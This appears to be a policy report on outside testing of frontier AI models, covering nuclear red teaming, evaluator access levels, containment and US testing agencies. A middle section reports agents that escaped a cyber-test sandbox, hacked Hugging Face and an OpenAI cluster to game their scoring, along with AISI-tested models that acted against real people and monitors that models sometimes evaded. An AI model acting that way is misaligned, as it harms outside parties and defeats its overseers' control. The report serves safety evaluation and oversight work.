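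Specialists disagreed about the value of the project when WIRED asked them in October 2025. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued that NNSA's red teaming could be inconclusive, because if Claude's training data had contained no sensitive nuclear material, the model would have had little to reveal whatever it was asked. She thought a classifier based on such a result and on common nuclear knowledge fell far short of nuclear safeguarding.

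Khlaaf's first point is right about what a negative result can show. A model that reveals nothing today may reveal something after its developer adds new data or improves its reasoning, so NNSA would have to repeat the test on later models. The point is a weaker objection to the classifier, which only has to detect that somebody seems to be looking for a secret, not recognise the secret itself. Common knowledge may be enough for that.

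Her point about safeguarding is partly about the word itself. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) explains that nuclear safeguards are meant to deter the spread of weapons by detecting the misuse of nuclear material or technology early. Inspectors who account for nuclear material check what a would-be bomb-maker most needs, whereas a chatbot filter checks only one source of advice, and people can turn to another chatbot.

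In the same article, Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, took a middle position. He wasn't very worried about current models but thought caution was sensible because nobody knew what models would be able to do in five years. He also wanted Anthropic to say more about the risk it had in mind. Anthropic replied that much of its safety work was meant to prepare for future risks.

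That is a fair defence of a precaution that takes little effort, but it doesn't answer Stephenson's request. NNSA may have good reasons for keeping its results secret, but Anthropic could describe in general terms which kind of actor it expects the classifier to stop. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether a 5% miss rate is acceptable. That rate might be acceptable for a novice who has to ask dozens of questions, since the classifier would have many chances to flag one, but a state programme that needs help with one problem might ask only once.

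### When politics interrupts the testing

The partnership also depended on good relations between Anthropic and the government. On 27 February 2026, during a dispute over how the Pentagon could use Claude, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and its uses of the company's technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Buntz (2026), in *Can your lab still use Claude?*, found that federally funded laboratories weren't sure whether they could keep using Claude.

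An order to stop using a company's technology can affect both testing its models for dangers and buying them as office tools, although these are different activities. A developer that runs no nuclear tests of its own can't easily replace NNSA, because no private contractor can decide to share Restricted Data. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 had a section on nuclear and radiological risks, but its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1 does not. The company's current policy has no nuclear category either, so the missing section doesn't prove that the testing stopped, but readers have no way to tell whether it did.

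The dispute also affected the government's cyber work. Parts of the NSA lost access to Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). Because the NSA's director decides which models cross the government's classified cyber threshold, the agency needs access to the leading models even when the government is in a dispute with their developers. A separate agreement covering only safety tests would make that access easier to maintain.

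### Biology and cyber

In biology and cybersecurity, experts without clearances can do much more of the work, because most of the relevant knowledge is public.

| Field | What an uncleared expert can judge | What a cleared expert can add |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Reactor physics, published history and policy | Whether an answer about weapon design is right, and why it matters |
| Biology | Most laboratory methods and published research on pathogens | Intelligence about particular groups, and lessons from past state programmes |
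| Cybersecurity | Whether an attack works, and whether its methods are already known publicly | Flaws that agencies keep secret, the defences of military networks, and how rival states operate |

For Claude 4, staff from the consultancy Deloitte with biosecurity experience spent three days testing whether the models could help with weapons development. They also wrote 33 knowledge questions, and Anthropic compared the models' answers with those of novices, people with relevant degrees and specialists with PhDs. A separate expert in bioengineering and biosecurity spent two days testing whether the models could help skilled people develop new weapons. Anthropic could publish these testers' conclusions, but it didn't publish NNSA's results.

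Anthropic withheld some of its thresholds and results as sensitive, but it shared its complete assessment with its testing partners. A company can decide for itself to show an outside reviewer results that are sensitive but not classified. To share a classified result, it would need the government's permission, and the reviewer would need a clearance.

Cleared experts are least necessary for judging whether an answer works in cybersecurity, where testers can run an attack against an isolated copy of the target and see whether they get in. Experts in biology or nuclear weapons cannot safely check an answer that way. In cybersecurity, cleared experts are more useful for judging the consequences. They may know, for example, that an apparently minor flaw exists in an important military system, or that a rival state has used a supposedly new method for years.

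A programme should use uncleared experts for most of its biology and cyber tests, because it can then recruit larger panels and publish more. Cleared experts can review the threat model beforehand and examine the most worrying results afterwards. If they find that the open tests missed something important, they can suggest a new question without explaining where the idea came from.

### Too few experts, and whose side they are on

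Few people understand weapons programmes well enough to judge a frontier model's advice, and most of them already have demanding government jobs. A company can't solve this simply by paying for clearances, because in the United States and Britain a government body or an approved employer must sponsor each applicant. US clearances are generally open only to American citizens, which excludes many AI engineers. Britain usually expects applicants to have lived there for about five years for Security Check (SC) clearance and ten for Developed Vetting (DV).

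Vetting often takes many months because investigators check applicants' finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and for the highest levels also interview people who know them. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 in June 2026 and released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so an expert who applied for a Top Secret clearance to test the first model might well have been waiting when the second came out. Programmes therefore need to clear a pool of people before they have a particular model to test. The pool should include some AI engineers, who would otherwise be the hardest to find at short notice.

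Experts who have clearances may not be neutral. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, is a large customer of Anthropic. Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* announced that Claude would be made available to about 10,000 people there, for work that includes nuclear deterrence. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed Livermore among the public bodies that the ban on Anthropic could disrupt. A Livermore scientist who had to report that Claude was dangerous might be arguing against a tool that colleagues use every day. This is a reason to have someone from another laboratory check the result, even if the scientist is honest.

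Governments also have conflicts of interest. If a model finds an unknown software flaw during a test, an intelligence agency might prefer to exploit the flaw rather than have the software's maker fix it. Officials may also want a model for military work and be reluctant to delay its release. Secrecy makes these conflicts harder to detect because it blocks the usual remedy, which is to let critics examine the evidence. Cleared experts who disagree with an official conclusion normally can't publish their reasons. A classified programme therefore needs a cleared reviewer who doesn't report to the people running the test.

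### Using federal research centres

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) proposes such a reviewer for the government's new cyber tests. It objects that Executive Order 14409 lets the director of the NSA both set the standard for a covered frontier model and decide which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency would catch an error. It recommends bringing in federally funded research and development centres.

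Universities, non-profit organisations and companies run these centres, and each centre has a long-term relationship with its sponsoring agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* counted 42 centres sponsored by 12 agencies. The centres exist to do research that neither the government nor private companies could do as well alone, and supporters expect them to recruit good scientists and give objective advice.

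Under the proposal, the Defense Department would choose centres to assess the models, and cleared officials would still make the final decision. The government already has a similar arrangement for cloud computing, in which outside assessors check a service before an agency authorises it. The proposal names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already have secure facilities and technical staff. Because their outside work is restricted, they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

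This deals with the shortage of cleared experts better than starting from nothing. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists has also proposed a new centre at the Commerce Department that could compete with industry for staff and develop better ways of measuring models. That may be worth doing in the long run, but the centre would first have to recruit people and, for classified work, get them cleared.

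The existing centres are more independent of developers than of the government. The NSA sponsors the computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so asking that centre to check the NSA's judgement would do little to answer the proposal's own objection. Lincoln Laboratory or the Software Engineering Institute would be a better choice, although both depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. A centre sponsored from outside the department would be more independent still, but its staff would need the right expertise.

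Time is the other difficulty. The order asks developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Federation accepts that another assessor would add time and expense, but considers both manageable. They would be easier to manage if the centre checked the test in advance, including its questions, tools and threshold, and then reviewed only close or surprising results within the 30 days.

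The proposal covers only cyber capabilities, but the nuclear field already has something similar. The three main US nuclear weapons laboratories, Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, are themselves federally funded research centres, and the Energy Department belongs to TRAINS, a taskforce of US agencies that test models for national-security risks. One laboratory could test a model and another could check the work, provided the second had no large contract with the developer.

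## Choosing outside evaluators, giving access and containing the test

Most outside testing involves no classified information, so a company has more freedom in choosing its evaluators. It also has to decide how much access to the model to give them and how to keep the test from causing harm, which several testers failed to do in July 2026.

### Contractors, non-profits and government bodies

A company may want outsiders to check its results, test the model by other methods or supply skills its staff lack. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes what some of the main evaluators specialise in. Apollo Research looks for "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers didn't intend. METR measures how much work a model can complete by itself, and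 the contractor Irregular tests cyber abilities.

Contractors offer speed and practical skill. Irregular says in *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* that frontier developers now use the set of cyber tests it built. Before a release, it typically runs thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one other for comparison, and finishes in two or three days. Besides OpenAI's models, it has tested models from Anthropic and Meta, according to The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes*. But these developers are its customers, and when some of its tests went wrong, Irregular delayed its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, until all the customers concerned had commented publicly.

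Turning down a developer's fee doesn't make an evaluator fully independent, because it may still need the developer's goodwill. METR, a non-profit, took no payment from OpenAI for investigating how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, though it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. It still needed OpenAI's goodwill. To their credit, the investigators say in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, though they stand by their conclusions.

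Government institutes are publicly funded. In July 2026, Britain's AISI tested seven models on simulated networks in a single exercise, with the developers' permission to switch off some safeguards. Institutes depend on that permission where testing is voluntary, as it is under the American government's agreements with developers.

| Type | Example from 2026, and what it tested | Who pays | Who controls publication |
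|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Irregular: whether models can carry out cyberattacks with many stages | The developer | The contractor, but it has reason to wait for its customers |
| Non-profit | METR: how OpenAI's models behaved during the Hugging Face incident | Not the developer, apart from free credits | METR, after OpenAI's redactions |
| Government institute | AISI: whether seven models could break into simulated networks | Taxpayers | The institute, which keeps sensitive results secret |

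A contractor is a good choice for a specialised test at short notice. If a release depends on the result, the company should also use an evaluator that it doesn't pay.

### What access means in practice

Two evaluators may both have "access" to a model, although one can only type questions and the other can retrain it. The main differences are these:

- Model version. Evaluators need the version that the company will release, or one close to it. Versions saved at earlier points in training can also show how fast an ability is growing.
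- Safeguards. Evaluators may get the public product, with its refusals and filters on, or a safeguards-off version.
- Visible reasoning. A model's written reasoning, or "chain of thought", can help show whether it failed at a task or declined to try.
- Fine-tuning. With the company's permission, evaluators can train the model further on their own examples.
- Information about training. If evaluators know which dangerous topics the training data covered, they can aim their tests at those.
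- Time. In a week, evaluators can run the tests they already have. They need longer to write new ones, or to find out why an old one failed.
- Protection of their questions. A company that stores an evaluator's questions could train its next model on them, even by accident. The contract can require the company to delete them, and some developers offer a setting under which they keep no record of queries.

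Evaluators can also save a lot of effort if they can see the probability that a model assigns to each possible answer. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 1% of the time. Evaluators who see only its answers need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the right one at least once. Evaluators who see the probabilities need only one attempt.

### Three levels of access

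Companies that sign the EU's code of practice promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define "appropriate" precisely. It allows three standards: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed an access level (AL) for each.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
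| When it might suit | Minor updates; low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Step changes in capability; release depends on the result; privacy tools make deep access safe |
| Model access | Questions and answers; visible reasoning; versions from during training; a safeguards-off version; filters on or off | AL1, plus fine-tuning, answer probabilities, control over how the model picks words, and the filters' responses | AL2, plus full access to internal activity and filters, and fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator sets |
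| Training data | Topics included and excluded; areas covered by safety training; the document setting out intended behaviour | Same as AL1 | Detailed contents, and how staff selected and filtered them |
| Set-up for users | Standing instructions; tools and permissions | AL1, plus non-public tool settings | AL2, plus the design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Company's own tests | A statement of what they found, including conflicting results | AL1, plus detailed methods | Full reports and records |
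| Safety measures | A list; the filters' design and performance | Same as AL1 | AL1, plus filter thresholds, safety training data and rules for staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as the minimum under the code, but warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply. Many engagements fall short of even that minimum. Irregular usually has two or three days rather than 20 business days, and the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 had one week.

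AL2 is less ambitious than the phrase "state of the art" suggests. Charnock and colleagues' examples of a company granting fine-tuning access and answer probabilities both date from 2023, which supports their view that companies could readily provide AL2. AL3 is more speculative, because they knew of no outside evaluator that had tested a closed model with full internal access.

More access of one kind can only partly make up for less of another. Seeing the model's output probabilities saves time because evaluators need fewer attempts. But a hidden behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances may be nearly impossible to find by asking the model questions, even for evaluators who have read all the training data. Extra documents help little if evaluators have no time to read them.

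The framework is most useful as a checklist. A contract should list each item of access rather than just name a level, because people who adopt the levels apply them differently. For example, Hurel and colleagues use Charnock and colleagues' levels but put raw reasoning and the model's standing instructions in AL2, not AL1. The code's definition of "best practice" is also a weak guarantee, because it refers partly to what model providers accept. If all companies offered little access, they could keep the standard low.

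### One engagement from contract to report

Suppose the company that makes the sick-note chatbot is about to release a new version. It asks a small group of testers to check whether the chatbot can forge a note that fools a school secretary.

1. Scope. The company suggests testing notes from family doctors. The testers want to include hospitals, since a pupil could choose either. If the company gets its way and the report's title still promises an answer about "medical notes", readers will think the testers checked more than they did.
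2. Payment. The testers can work for nothing, or the company can pay a fixed fee in advance. A fee that falls due only when the company accepts the report is a bad sign, and so is the promise of a bigger contract next year.
3. Access. The contract names the version, the safeguards and the number of days. The testers should worry if the company replaces the model halfway through, or if the chatbot keeps refusing and nobody can explain why.
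4. Tests. The testers own their questions, and the company agrees not to store them or train on them. If the next chatbot does much better on these questions than on new ones of the same difficulty, the questions have probably leaked.
5. Boundaries. The chatbot can send emails during the test, so both sides agree whom it may write to, who will watch and who can stop it. They have failed if a real doctor receives a request for headed paper.
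6. Draft. The company may correct mistakes and remove trade secrets, but it may not change the conclusions. Readers should be suspicious of a gap in the argument with no note that the company removed something.
7. Publication. The testers may publish by a fixed date, whatever they find. If their report appears only after the release, or if the company quotes its favourable half and they have no right to reply, the company has used their name without accepting their scrutiny.

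METR's work on the Hugging Face incident had some of these strengths and weaknesses. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice to address gaps they had noted in their data. They received about 1,300 full records of the models' actions and reasoning.

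OpenAI decided what the outside evaluators could investigate. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI limited the review to 7–13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records were from 7 July or later. OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent another incident were outside the review's scope.

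OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning. METR opened its report by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. Other evaluators should include a similar statement, because a company could then hide an important deletion only if the evaluator agreed to mislead readers.

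One commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms" and wanted editorial independence and the access that American air-crash investigators have. That would be the right standard after a serious incident. For a routine test, a company can reasonably ask to remove trade secrets, as long as it can't decide what the evaluator concludes.

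### Why companies limit access

Companies worry most about theft. Evaluators with deep access could work out parts of a model's design, and a criminal who broke into the evaluators' systems could use a version of the model without safeguards. Charnock and colleagues reply that the model can stay on the company's own servers, with evaluators working through a controlled connection or on site. Companies can also log what each evaluator does and issue accounts that expire.

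In March 2026, attackers stole an access key from METR, an outside evaluator, and spent three weeks using public models, consuming credits worth about $600,000. Another group probed METR's systems in May, while a fault had left some sensitive test results exposed. METR (2026) found no evidence that anybody took them. It has since hired a head of security and separated its public website services from its internal systems. METR's barriers between ordinary and sensitive data limited the damage in March, since the stolen key gave access only to public models. A company can reasonably demand such barriers before it shares an unreleased model. But it can't assume that its own systems are much safer, since OpenAI lost control of part of its research network in July.

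An evaluator who works for several developers may also unintentionally leak one company's ideas to another. Confidentiality agreements and separate teams reduce this risk, but small evaluators may not have enough staff for separate teams.

Outside tests also take employees' time. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with the evaluators and using standard terms, such as those in the AEF-1 standard for outside evaluations, so the two sides don't have to negotiate everything from scratch.

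Delay is the hardest objection to answer, because 20 business days is four weeks, and the company may still be changing the model. Evaluators could do most of their work on a nearly finished version and repeat the most important tests on the final one. The company would then wait only for the repeated tests.

Charnock and colleagues also argue that the benefits of more access may outweigh these drawbacks. Their better argument is that shallow tests miss dangerous abilities. They also argue that companies already volunteer for outside assessments, but this is not a strong argument, because a company that volunteers for a cheap, shallow test might sensibly refuse an expensive, intrusive one.

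### How OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on several models. It had switched off some safeguards and tried to isolate the models from the internet. The models worked as agents, with many copies tackling separate tasks. Most of those responsible for what followed were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI gives these dates in its technical report:

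| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | During training, agents begin leaving messages for one another, and some reach the internet. An internal team notices. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that they don't need to stop it. |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity disables an internal service. OpenAI takes it offline and removes the agents' access. |
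| 7–8 July | Cyber tests resume, and agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network, connects it with the intrusion and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

The agents were trying to cheat. METR found that about 1,200 of them had used an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face, where they hoped to find clues to how OpenAI would score their answers. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks were ones that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Most agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they carried on because they believed OpenAI would also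 check how they had found it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that its scoring included no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI (2026) reported that they also used exposed login details for accounts on four other services. Separately, they took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

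Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised its models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence, ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported. OpenAI shut down and encrypted the research model. It also put a two-week pause on one stage of training for the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August.

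Better barriers might have stopped the agents, but OpenAI also missed chances to stop them itself. Staff saw signs of trouble in May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and the leaders handling the July outage didn't understand how significant the agents' messages were. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Because it kept its own investigation outside METR's scope, the public has only OpenAI's account of why it didn't respond faster.

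### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI wrote its new containment rules on the assumption that some barrier will fail. Risky tests must run behind two independent network barriers, and the models must not reach the internet, even indirectly through a service they share with other systems. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added encryption of saved versions and a requirement to complete an alignment test before employees can use the model, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

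Automated monitors now read the models' reasoning and actions during training and tests that involve tools. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers.

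OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. This is weak evidence that they would catch the next incident, because OpenAI studied this one and improved the monitors to catch the same kinds of behaviour. Astra is also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI is therefore right to add more barriers around the models as well as monitoring them.

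OpenAI is writing incident-reporting rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, who can stop a test and who tells outsiders that a model has affected them. Such rules might have required on-call staff to justify letting the run continue on 27 June.

### Containing an outsider's test

Outside evaluators had similar accidents that month. Irregular set up a test involving a fictional company whose name matched a real website. A set-up mistake gave the models internet access, and a few attacked the real site. This happened in fewer than one in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security software was little help in detecting the attacks on the real site, because attacking was part of the test.

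AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of 122 runs, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, described in AISI's *Incident Report*, a model tried to add harmful code to a public software project and pressed a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

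Internet access makes a cyber test more realistic, but evaluators can often supply the tools it needs on a closed network. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test.

Two easier precautions would help too. Evaluators can check that every task has a permitted solution, since OpenAI's agents and some of AISI's were working on tasks that were impossible or that the agents believed were impossible. Evaluators can also tell the model where it must stop, which AISI had not done clearly. In OpenAI's early experiments, using the instructions and software from its commercial coding product cut attacks on outside systems to less than 1% of their previous rate. Evaluators would need to check that such instructions don't also lower the capability score.

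Contracts should set a deadline for reporting accidents. AISI stopped its tests within an hour of the alert on 28 July but didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI then promised to review its rules for outside tests. American law may not fill this gap. Two members of Congress cited the Hugging Face incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill's reporting duty covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", so it would not have required OpenAI to report that incident.

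## The civilian testing programme in the United States

The US government does most of its unclassified testing of AI models through a small centre in the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It tests unreleased models only if their developers agree, and it has no power to stop a release.

### From safety institute to standards centre

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement standards for American industry. The government founded the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that includes "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. Nearly all its published work carries the name CAISI.

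The 2025 change affected the centre's aims more than its daily work. ExecutiveGov, a news site about government contracting, reported that the centre would keep similar responsibilities, including security guidance, voluntary standards and tests for national-security risks. But the U.S. Department of Commerce also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. These jobs can conflict, because officials who promote American AI abroad also have to judge whether American models are dangerous. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI, covering the adoption of American AI at home and abroad, its security, and competition with China. None explicitly mentioned testing for dangerous capabilities.

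CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident alone used computing worth 4% of CAISI's annual funding. The centre therefore can't test many models in depth without help from developers and other agencies.

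### The TRAINS taskforce

Much of that help comes through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, which the institute formed on 20 November 2024 and chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's main domains as nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. NIST says only that members contribute expertise, infrastructure and resources, but their usual work suggests what each can add.

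| Founding member | What it can bring |
|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Methods of measurement, and agreements with developers |
| Defense Department, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the NSA | Knowledge of military operations and foreign hackers; secure computers |
| Energy Department and ten national laboratories | Nuclear weapons specialists, scientists in other fields and classified facilities |
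| Department of Homeland Security, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Knowledge of which civilian systems are most exposed |
| National Institutes of Health | Specialists in biology and medicine |

By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies. They develop new tests, assess risks together and hold joint red-teaming exercises. If CAISI found that a model could break into a certain kind of software, for example, CISA could say whether power companies relied on that software.

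### Who tests for what

In October 2024 President Biden divided the work among the agencies. Under the Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they had these roles:

- The AI Safety Institute was developers' main contact. It led unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and for models' ability to act autonomously.
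- The NSA was to develop classified tests of cyber capabilities.
- The Energy Department, mainly through its nuclear security agency, NNSA, led the work on nuclear and radiological risks.
- The Energy Department, Homeland Security and the institute were to plan classified tests for chemical and biological risks.

This division was sensible because companies could deal with one civilian office, while the agencies that held the classified information ran the tests that required it.

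In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that "rescinds and replaces" the earlier one, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Much of the division of responsibilities remains in other documents, however. NIST's official page for the centre, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still gives it the lead on unclassified tests, and Executive Order 14409 gives the NSA a central role in classified cyber testing.

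The centre's list of risks no longer includes autonomy. The page gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of "demonstrable risks". These are only examples, so the centre may still test whether models can act autonomously. But the risk from autonomy has been at least as demonstrable as the others since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Agreements with developers

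Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, which gave the institute access to their major new models before and after release. The institute used that access in joint tests with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, which lists tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements cover tests before release, assessment afterwards and joint research, and they allow tests in classified settings. Developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, and staff from other agencies can take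 part in the tests.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the announcement a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. But the agreements are voluntary, and NIST expects them to lead to "voluntary product improvements", so a developer can still release a model despite an unfavourable result.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That is a large number for a small centre, but it doesn't show how thorough the tests were or whether any developer changed a model because of them. The public has seen detailed results from only a few.

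The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI* reported that the department had removed a web page about the agreements. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, was still asking for an explanation in August. The removal doesn't mean that the agreements ended.

### What CAISI found in Chinese models

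CAISI's most detailed public reports concern Chinese models. It can download many of these and test them without the developer's cooperation.

| Published | Model | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks, with four American models for comparison | Behind the American models in performance, cost and security |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind the leading American models |
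| 17 July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Capabilities, safeguards and resistance to hijacking | Cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026 |
| 23 July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | A cyber benchmark and a simulated company network | Well behind the leading American models, but ahead of GLM-5.2 |

To compare models across many benchmarks, CAISI (2026) borrowed a method from school exams called item response theory. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The model's probability of success is then

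p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI converts abilities to a points scale on which a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

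This overall score is a poor guide to danger, because CAISI gave mathematics the same weight as cyber. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on three mathematics tests but solved about 32% of the cyber tasks, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5. CAISI estimated the 32% from a subset of the tasks. A company or agency worried about hacking needs the cyber score by itself. CAISI calculated both scores for GLM-5.2, which was about four months behind in cyber but six months behind overall.

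The V4 Pro report also shows why outside tests are useful. DeepSeek's own results suggested that the model was only about two months behind. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results and included private tasks that were unlikely to be in the model's training data.

Politics may affect such reports. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which announced CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation, quotes Lutnick as saying it was clear that "American AI dominates". But CAISI later found that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. That result did not suit an administration promoting American AI, so the measurements seem more trustworthy than the announcements around them.

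### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), staff ran the model on the centre's own servers. They first reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check their setup. On a benchmark that measures how far a model gets in exploiting known software flaws, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview.

CAISI ran the capability tests on the American models with their external filters switched off, but every model kept the refusals learned in training, which could have lowered some scores. Refusals probably had little effect on GLM-5.2's cyber score, since the model refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks in a separate test of its safeguards.

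GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result is evidence of weak safeguards but does not show that the model would give a novice any uplift.

The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 on an attack against a simulated company network (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged step 28.5.

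With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate runs from less than 1% to about 45%. The network was also easier to attack than most real ones because it had no active defenders and its designers had deliberately left a way in.

The evaluation's main strength was its speed. The institutes published it a week after Kimi K3's release and four days before Moonshot's planned deadline for letting anyone download the model. The institutes couldn't affect Moonshot's decision, but companies had a few days' warning of what attackers would soon be able to run for themselves.

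### The June 2026 limits on publication

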